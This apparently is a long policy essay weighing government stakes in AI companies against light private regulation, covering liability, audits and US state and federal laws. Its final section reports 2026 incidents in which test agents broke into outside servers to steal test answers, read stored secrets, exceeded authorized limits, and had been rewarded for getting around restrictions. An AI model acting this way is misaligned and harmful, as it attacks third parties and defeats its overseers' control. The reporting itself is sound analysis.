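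The next administration would inherit any stakes this one bought. Doug Farrar, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said that stakes in the AI supply chain could give a future president leverage, "especially a Democrat who wants to seriously regulate this industry," as the Cato Institute reported in October. Republicans who support government shareholdings under Trump may like them less under his successor. The same concern applies to Sanders's bill, which would have Trump appoint the first commissioners, even though Sanders told reporters that he did not have "great confidence" that Trump would do the right thing about AI stakes, according to Common Dreams (2026). The commissioners' protection from dismissal might not hold, since Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 despite a similar rule.

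### The record of state-owned companies

R Street followed Thierer's essay with three European cases, which it presents as a history of golden shares. The cases involve ordinary shareholdings, some of them large. They support a narrower conclusion than R Street's claim that government ownership reliably produces stagnation, cronyism and decline.

The first case is Deutsche Telekom, which Germany privatized in 1996 while keeping a large stake. R Street says that state backing let the company protect its old copper network while Scandinavia moved ahead in broadband. But the Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor, Norway's largest telecom company, and the Swedish state is the biggest shareholder in Telia. A dominant company has reason to delay replacing an old network whether its owners are public or private. Britain sold its last shares in BT in 1993 and was still slow to replace copper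 with fiber.

Airbus fits the critics' account better, though R Street concedes that the record is mixed. Its A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, partly because European governments had insisted on dividing the work between countries. The French president and the German chancellor then negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. But private investors had not produced a European rival to Boeing, and Airbus has delivered more airliners than Boeing every year since 2019.

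Renault is the most useful case for judging a small stake in an AI company. France owned 15 percent of the carmaker in 2015, when a new law gave long-term shareholders double votes unless a company opted out. Renault's board wanted to opt out, but the government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily to almost 20 percent and used the extra votes to defeat the board. A government can buy more shares to gain votes, and unlike other minority investors, it can also pass a law that changes its rights as a shareholder.

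Broader studies support the critics. The economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed the research in 2001 and concluded that private companies are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Thierer quotes reports from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, that found state-owned companies suffer from political interference and are vulnerable to patronage. Most of this evidence concerns companies that a government controls, so it applies well to Sanders's bill but poorly to a 5 percent stake. The OECD also thinks better rules can reduce the problems, and it advises governments to make different officials responsible for owning companies and for regulating them.

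### From the boardroom to the model

A government with enough shares could influence AI research through ordinary company decisions. Directors choose the chief executive and approve the budget. The budget determines which teams get computing power, and therefore which ideas they can test. Managers approve the written guidelines for how a model should behave. Human and automated graders score the model's answers against those guidelines, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies also give a model standing instructions that it processes before every conversation, and they can change these in minutes without retraining.

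Private owners can also misuse these powers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours, and anyone who distrusted Grok could switch to a competitor. Switching might not help if one public body had votes at every leading company.

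Sanders's commission would be in roughly that position. His bill forbids it to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but seven people with one set of goals could vote the same way at every company without coordinating anything. Some of the commission's political influence over research would also be deliberate. Sanders told reporters that the commission's members could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, so research into automating office work would be an obvious target. He would call this democracy, and private boards also choose research for non-scientific reasons. But the commission could wrongly block a line of research at every large American company at once.

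Public funding already shows how politics can affect which subjects are researched. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's university research, announced that it would no longer support work on combating misinformation if the results could be used to restrict speech. It canceled hundreds of grants on that and other subjects, including many on diversity. Libertarians who disliked that research could still see the danger in a new administration ending projects that scientific reviewers had approved, which is the kind of control Polanyi objected to.

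The government can also influence model outputs through conditions on its purchases. In July 2025 Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid. The concern had some basis, since Google's image generator had produced racially diverse pictures of popes and Vikings in early 2024. The order applies only to what the government buys, and companies can partly satisfy it by disclosing a model's instructions and test results. They could build a separate model for the government, but it is cheaper to build a single model that suits every customer.

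Thierer gives another example of influence without ownership. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and a late-night host's jokes about Trump. These threats and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic weaken the claim that public shares would create a new danger to speech, because officials can already pressure AI companies. Companies can usually challenge that pressure in court. Shares would add a less visible method, because a director could ask management to change a model's guidelines without issuing an order, signing a contract or giving a public reason.

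NetChoice's *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* calls this backdoor control over what models produce. NetChoice is a trade association for internet companies, not a libertarian group, and its members have an obvious interest in keeping the government out of their boardrooms. But David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, also opposed government stakes in the leading companies (Ma 2026, in Fortune).

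### Shares without votes

Kalash has the best reply to these objections, because he accepts most of the critics' fears. He proposes putting the government's shares in an independent fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The shares would carry few votes or none, and the government would get no special power over models' outputs. Companies would still have to compete for contracts and obey competition and safety law, and the fund could not rescue them if they failed.

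Such a stake would give the government very little control, so Thierer's first and fourth dangers would mostly disappear while the rules held. The Renault case and Farrar's remark suggest that the rules might not hold, especially in a crisis, when officials would look for any means of control they already had. Even so, a non-voting 5 percent stake would add little to the power of a government that can already stop a company from releasing a model.

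A passive stake would do less to prevent capture, because even a shareholder without votes wants its shares to rise. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a fund with 5 percent of the company would lose about $4 billion at the March 2026 valuation. That is a small sum for the federal government, and officials with good reasons for the rule would probably ignore the loss. Under Sanders's bill, a 10 percent fall across the industry would cost the fund $700 billion, twice its planned annual payments to the public, and a commission that wanted to slow AI down would have to justify smaller payments to voters.

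OpenAI's financial position makes a bailout another worry. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* points out that the government would be more likely to rescue a company it partly owned. Kalash and Sanders would both bar their funds from paying for a bailout. Congress could still fund a rescue with other money, and might be more willing to if millions of people expected a dividend.

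Advocates of public ownership can fairly reply that private companies capture regulators too. Sanders complains that AI companies can spend heavily against politicians who oppose them. Masnick notes that Marc Andreessen, a leading investor in AI, accepted a seat on a government policy board while Trump was discussing stakes in AI companies. Libertarians have always accepted that private companies do this, and Stigler's theory is mainly about private firms. They propose giving the government fewer favors to hand out. This works for new subsidies and licenses, but less well for purchases the government has to make anyway, since the armed forces will keep buying AI whoever owns it.

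Taxes can share the gains without giving officials a reason to favor particular companies. The United States already takes 21 percent of corporate profits, whichever company makes them. OpenAI's plan would instead give the government a stake in today's leading developers but not in the startups that might replace them. Thierer prefers broad taxes to public ownership, Schneier and his co-author suggest taxing data centers' energy use, and Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies or capital gains. Shares have one advantage over a tax on profits, since a company can become enormously valuable years before it makes any. Sanders also wants shares so that the public can refuse what the companies plan to do, which a tax would not allow.

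## Private competition under light rules as the alternative, 2023 to 2026

People who oppose public ownership of AI companies still have to explain what would stop a private company from building something dangerous. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested one answer to a US Senate committee, a federal agency that would license the most capable models. Many free-market writers saw his proposal as an attempt to shut out competitors. The Daily Economy's December 2025 essay *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* still cites it as evidence that industries welcome regulation when it serves them.

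The critics would rather have private developers compete under light rules, meaning general law on fraud, contracts and liability, plus perhaps a few narrow duties to disclose risks or secure models. Nobody would need a license to train a model, and the state would own no developers.

### Five instruments

The critics propose five main instruments, though few of them support all five.

1. Existing law would come first. Someone whom an AI product harms can sue its maker, and prosecutors can charge a person who uses AI to commit fraud. Huddleston and DeHaven want policymakers to find out what the law already covers before they write new rules. Thierer has argued much the same at the R Street Institute since 2023.
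2. Developers would publish how they manage the worst risks, and report serious accidents. Dean Ball supports this because he thinks it would help in almost any future.
3. Private auditors and insurers would check the developers. In the version Ball favors, the government charters and inspects the auditors, and the auditors inspect the companies. An insurer has its own reason to look closely, since it pays for the accidents.
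4. The government would buy AI under contract, as Tabarrok proposes, and find another supplier if it disliked the terms.
5. Some developers would publish their model weights, so that anyone could run, study or adapt the models without asking permission.

Huddleston and DeHaven would also restrict the government's own use of data and AI, to protect civil liberties.

Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, explained why he would wait before going further when he spoke to the podcaster Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in September 2025. He thinks AI could do harm, and puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. But he also thinks nobody knows enough yet about how the technology will work or who will profit from it, and that early rules are hard to undo. Many AI laws, for example, apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of computing power to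 train. Ball expects that test to work less well over time, and would rather apply rules to companies that spend heavily on research, whatever they build.

He also expects interest groups to capture any central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs instead of preventing catastrophes. He points to laws that keep AI out of mental health care. He would base oversight on bank supervision, in which examiners study how a company runs itself and tell it what to fix, without approving each product.

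Ball favors waiting to regulate, but not indefinitely. He opposed California's first big AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but supported its milder successor a year later, partly because new "reasoning" models had impressed him. He also favors acting early against specific dangers, for instance by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders for viruses.

Ball grants that it is reasonable to doubt that markets, insurance and lawsuits will deal efficiently with a very unlikely catastrophe, and says the government may have to add some incentive. This is a large concession, because catastrophes are the main reason people give for nationalizing AI.

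### When a company cannot pay for the harm

An example with invented numbers shows why liability may fail. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk, taking it would leave the public as a whole $8 billion better off on average but the company's owners $1 billion worse off, so the owners have a financial reason to skip it.

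In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell showed that judgment-proof defendants, those who can't pay what a court orders, have too little reason to take care. They also have too little reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would pay for losses they could otherwise leave to their victims.

The largest AI companies are worth more than the one in the example. The price reported for 5 percent of OpenAI in July 2026 implies that the whole company is worth about $850 billion. Its owners would face an expected loss of $8.5 billion from the same 1 percent risk, which is close to the $10 billion of expected harm. However, much of a company's share value would vanish after a disaster, so the victims would get far less than the owners lost. Some disasters also cost more than $1 trillion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in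 2020 that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. A 1 percent risk of causing a similar pandemic would mean $160 billion of expected harm, while the owners' expected loss would still be $8.5 billion.

Liability works much better for ordinary injuries. A company that might owe $50 million for a defective product can pay it, and has good reason to prevent the defect if prevention is cheaper. Ball adds that many of the technical fixes are the same for ordinary and catastrophic harms. He thinks that what would prevent cases like *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, would also help prevent the misuse of AI for biological weapons.

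One reply to the judgment-proof problem is compulsory insurance. Suppose the law required the company in the first example to buy $200 billion of cover. A fair premium would be 1 percent of that, or $2 billion. Added to the $1 billion expected loss the company already faced, the premium would raise its expected cost to $3 billion. The company would then pay for the $2 billion precaution, provided that the insurer could check the work and lower the premium.

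That much insurance would be hard to buy. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024 to cover every kind of disaster, and nobody has the accident records needed to price an AI catastrophe. Congress faced the same difficulty with nuclear power in 1957. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, so Congress capped liability and had the government promise the other $500 million. Compulsory insurance can also act as a license, since a company that no insurer will cover can't operate. Libertarians may still prefer it to a government license, because a company that one insurer turns down can try another.

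Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for near misses. Suppose the careless company also has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. If a court then charged it $90 billion, the expected charge would be $9 billion, equal to the part of the expected harm that ordinary liability misses. The company could just about afford to pay. But a court would have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. A near miss that did $10 million of damage would therefore support a penalty of perhaps $90 million. There may also be no near miss before the disaster.

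The remaining reply is to impose duties before anything goes wrong. Shavell regarded companies' inability to pay as a reason for safety regulation. Letting officials choose the precautions is open to Hayek's objection that they don't know enough to choose well. Disclosure and auditing are a compromise in which the company chooses its own precautions and outsiders check whether it has taken them.

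### What California and Illinois enacted

Several American states have now written parts of this compromise into law.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with extra duties for big companies | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same group | Much the same, but report within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year | 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
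| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | Show expertise and independence | State criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | Register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest | 2029 |

Ball supported the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved that September. New York passed a similar law. In all three states, the main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) calculations.

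The Illinois law goes furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, explains that a company's framework must cover how it will identify and respond to models that could cause a catastrophe, and how it protects unreleased weights. A catastrophe means one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident counts only if a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If anyone is in imminent danger, the company must warn the authorities within 24 hours.

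The outside auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state can fine the company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act stops local governments in Illinois from making their own AI rules.

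SB 53 and SB 315 fit the critics' program fairly well, because no official approves a model before release and each company writes its own plan. That freedom is also the main weakness, because a company could publish an undemanding plan, follow it and pass its audit. The fines alone can't deter much, since $3 million is trivial beside the $2 billion the company in the example saves by skipping its precaution. If these laws work, it will be because customers and journalists read the reports, employees use the whistleblower protections, and injured people use the published promises as evidence in court.

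California's SB 813 began closer to Ball's 2025 proposal, which would protect developers from lawsuits if they passed a private body's inspection. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have given them immunity from civil suits over harm done by AI that an approved private body had certified. In one example, certification would cut a company's expected cost from $1 billion to nothing, so the result would depend heavily on how strict the certifier was. SB 3444, a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, would likewise protect developers that publish safety plans from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

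California dropped the immunity from SB 813 before it was signed in September 2026. The law lets the state recognize "independent verification organizations" but doesn't require developers to hire one. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a later lawsuit, so a company can show a jury that it passed and still lose. This is probably the law closest to the critics' ideal, but its weakness is that the companies most in need of an inspection can decline one.

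California's other new law, AB 1405, is harder for libertarians to accept. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit from 2029 without registering and paying a yearly fee. Libertarians have fought similar requirements in other trades for decades, because they can keep out newcomers and raise prices. But competition may strengthen private auditors' incentive to please the companies that hire them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. AB 1405 stops an auditor from negotiating for a job with a company during its audit, and SB 813 says that a recognized auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but under both laws an auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year.

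### Fifty sets of rules or one

Supporters of light rules disagree about whether the federal government should override these state laws. In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which states would hold off on regulating AI. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill failed later that year.

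President Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even without an act of Congress, pressure may have changed state law. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

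Huddleston fears that a patchwork of state laws will disrupt innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an industry group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A startup with ten employees can't easily track that many. Huddleston and other free-market analysts look to Congress, not the president, to solve the problem. At the same event in May 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said that the authority to override state law lies with Congress (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)).

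The Daily Economy essay takes a more suspicious view. It appeared just before Trump signed his order, when reports suggested that he would create a national regulatory system, and it described such a system as a first step toward "nationalizing the evolution of intelligence itself." The order created no such system, and a single federal rulebook would in any case be ordinary regulation rather than nationalization. The essay does support using federal power to prevent regulation. It argues that Congress should stop all fifty states from restricting AI, as long as no federal agency gains new powers.

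Ball worries less about state regulation. In a mid-2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he praises the states as laboratories and notes that California, New York and Illinois have converged on similar disclosure rules. He thinks the real patchwork problems come from other laws, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy. OpenAI, his new employer, has endorsed the three states' disclosure laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Readers of Stigler might suspect that a market leader supports these rules because they hinder competitors, though the $500 million threshold spares startups the heaviest duties.

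Congress came closest to a settlement in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI and, in exchange, required large developers to have a licensed auditor inspect them every six months. Both provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). That limit should appeal to anyone who shares Higgs's worry about temporary powers that last. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that even a three-year ban on state regulation was too long, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

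Their next version, the FRONTIER Act, would have the Commerce Department license private verification organizations. Each of the very largest developers would choose one and give it access to the company's operations. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball used to work, calls this system the core of the bill. The bill would require more of companies than Illinois does. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the verifier must judge whether a company's precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a weak plan would no longer be enough. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day could also reach $365 million in a year for a single violation. But if Commerce defines "acceptable" by deciding who may be a verifier, private governance would start to resemble ordinary regulation carried out by contractors.

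The bill has since moved further from what the critics want. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. States could then set stricter rules, so companies would still face much of the patchwork that Huddleston wanted to remove.

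### Exports and published weights

Export controls divide the critics because they restrict trade for the sake of defense, a reason classical liberals have accepted since Adam Smith. The AI plan Ball drafted for the White House in 2025 called for stricter enforcement of the controls on advanced chips. But he was appalled when the government restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, with about 90 minutes' notice by his account. Foreign partners had already told him they feared America would cut off their access to its models during a dispute.

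Chip controls matter to the argument against nationalization because they are supposed to preserve the American lead without changing who owns the laboratories. In practice they have been erratic. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. By November members of both parties wanted a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. A libertarian who rejects both chip controls and a state project has to accept a smaller lead or explain why it doesn't matter.

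Publishing model weights shortens a lead even more, but Ball has become less sure about publishing them. He told Wiblin that he entered the field to defend open models because he feared a world where everyone depended on one AI company worth $50 trillion. By mid-2026 he was calling himself a "spiritual supporter" of open models who found the economics and the security problems "pretty rough." He is more hopeful about open models for robots, since a lawnmower company won't train its own model and he doesn't expect robot models to raise the same security problems.

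Open weights also undermine the critics' other tools. A developer that has published a model can't withdraw it, fix it or see what people do with it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so an insurer would be covering the behavior of strangers. Ball admits that the government can't stop a determined person from building a dangerous open model without "massive government intrusion into private life." He would rely on later defenses, such as screening DNA orders and watching for outbreaks. That approach makes sense for biological weapons, which require physical materials, but there are fewer chances to stop a hacker, who needs only a computer.

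### How much competition there is

The critics want competition both to produce better AI and to keep power divided. In *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, stresses the second aim. He draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, who thought that private associations protect individuals from the state. McGarry argues that even a profit-seeking business such as Anthropic can be a counterweight to government.

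There are few such businesses. The FRONTIER Act's top category covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts their number at roughly five. They are also less independent than rivals in most industries. Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic, Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and most of the industry depends on Nvidia's chips.

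The lead in frontier AI changes hands. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023, but later leads were shorter. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in 2024 or 2025. However, a ranking by users is weak evidence about models that companies keep for themselves. If a company used an unreleased model to speed up its own research, its real lead could grow while the public rankings stayed close.

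Open models have followed closely too. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that they were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025, using a broader index of test scores, it put the average lag at about three months. Because the methods differ, the gap may not have shrunk by that much. Ball expects the gap to widen for a while, because few companies can afford to spend billions of dollars on a model and then give it away. If he is right, open models will be a weaker check on the leading companies just as those companies become more powerful.

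It is less clear that competition makes companies careful. The Daily Economy says that a company that makes mistakes loses users at once. This is often true when the mistake harms the user. A bank, for example, won't keep paying for a model that leaks its customers' data. But the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker, and the attacker has no reason to stop using the model. Competition therefore gives a company little reason to protect people who aren't its customers.

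A duty that applies to every leading company reduces this problem, because a careful company no longer falls behind by doing what its rivals must also do. This is probably the best argument for the disclosure and audit laws over competition alone. Such a duty doesn't help if all the companies are moving too fast, and an agreement among them to slow down could break antitrust law. Ball is interested in having the Federal Trade Commission promise publicly not to sue over a narrow agreement of that kind. He also warns that companies can disguise anticompetitive moves as safety measures, and cites one of Anthropic's safeguards as an example, though he was about to join a competitor of Anthropic. Officials would therefore have to judge whether a proposed slowdown was about safety or profits.

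## Accidents at private laboratories and the renewed calls for control, July to December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Other AI companies soon admitted to similar accidents. Over the next few months, some of the leading developers slowed parts of their work, though no law required it, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman called on the government to seize the companies without paying for them.

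### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said the models had searched for the test's answers and taken them from Hugging Face's database.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

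Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, three days after it ended. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on July 21 and published a full technical report on August 26. These disclosures were fairly quick, but OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behavior behind it first appeared in May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions.

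OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company limited them to events between July 7 and 13. The groups could therefore study the attack but not the weeks when OpenAI overlooked the warnings.

Other disclosures took longer. Anthropic said on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta also admitted that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The government reportedly learned of it only months later.

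These accidents support Aschenbrenner's claim that companies in a race will run systems they can't contain. After the attack, OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity," which suggests it had previously traded some safety for speed. But a laboratory without competitors can also ignore an alarm, so the accidents don't prove that competition caused the failure.

### Slowing down without a law

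OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the company stopped training its latest models in September after further incidents and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

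In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should slow down. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly controlled agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

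Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He doesn't want to stop AI development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

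Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. By December both had let some in, but *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that neither had given them the full access it had promised. Companies have trade secrets to protect even when they have nothing embarrassing to hide. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic and complained that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative."

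Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter only because the state can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator invited in by a company can only publish a complaint or leave. This is a weakness, although METR's public complaint at least warned readers not to rely too much on the assessment.

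On November 30 Anthropic revealed that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its behavior, and it may wait longer if the work isn't finished. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wrote that no security incident had forced the delay.

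Anthropic also began a trial rule that bars its researchers, for 14 days, from using a newly trained frontier model to help build a more capable one. They may still use the model for safety and security research, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued during the training delay. The company therefore slowed down, but less than it would have with a complete six-week stop.

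### An accord, a task force and an election

On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force," Gizmodo reported.

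The president had little sympathy for Amodei's broader plan. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the president called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the September essay. On November 19 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said its bad elements needed careful management.

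Members of Congress proposed stronger measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or shut down powerful AI systems. Senator Sanders introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence.

The November midterm elections improved the prospects for regulation. Groups that favored AI regulation spent $44.4 million, while the industry's supporters spent $27.9 million, according to Ynet (2026), citing Politico. Democrats won four Republican districts that the pro-regulation groups had targeted. In exit polls, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a decisive or major factor in their choice.

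The result is weak evidence that voters want to slow frontier research. The campaign dealt heavily with jobs, child safety and noisy data centers near homes, and the exit-poll figure doesn't separate these concerns from the fear of runaway agents. Democrats also did well nationally, so they might have won the four districts anyway. Alex Bores, a prominent candidate of the safety camp in New York, lost his primary in June even though safety groups spent $19 million on the race and their opponents spent $8 million.

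### Seizure without payment

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argued for seizing the AI companies in an October 30 column for the news site Zeteo, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026). He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few untrustworthy billionaires. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He argues that people who say such things are either sincere, and building something no private owner should have, or misleading investors.

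Some readers thought Ackerman wanted the government to rescue the companies. Three days later he republished the piece with a new introduction, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026), which says that the owners should get nothing. He had not known that France paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. He treats the dispute as one about sovereignty, or who ultimately rules, and says the Defense Production Act "can be the lever of victory."

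The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to nationalizing AI labs because its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require just compensation for property the government took. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion after its stock-market listing, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). That is more than the United States spends on defense in a year.

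Ackerman also attacks an Anthropic-backed bill that would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He says this would permit AI to kill up to 50 people. This criticism is unfair because the threshold only determines when regulators may block a model in advance. A company whose model killed ten people could still face lawsuits, and Amodei says new rules should not weaken that liability.

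Like Aschenbrenner's comparison with private nuclear arsenals, Ackerman's argument works only if AI is mainly a weapon. He also complains that AI companies are becoming part of the national security state, but seizing them would give that state full control of their models. In 2026 the new owner would have been the administration that tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

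In August, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders had proposed a different condition for a takeover in their essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that both companies began as safer alternatives to corporate AI and then gave in to the same commercial pressures. Investors have since accepted Anthropic at an enormous price, so the essay's condition has not been met for that company. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027.

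### The libertarian replies

*Reason* responded to Amodei's first essay on September 14 with *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026). The article expresses doubt that any agency could supply neutral evaluators while the president is extending his control over the executive branch. It quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who says that however good the intentions, the plan must take account of "a realpolitik of global technological control," meaning that rival governments may not cooperate.

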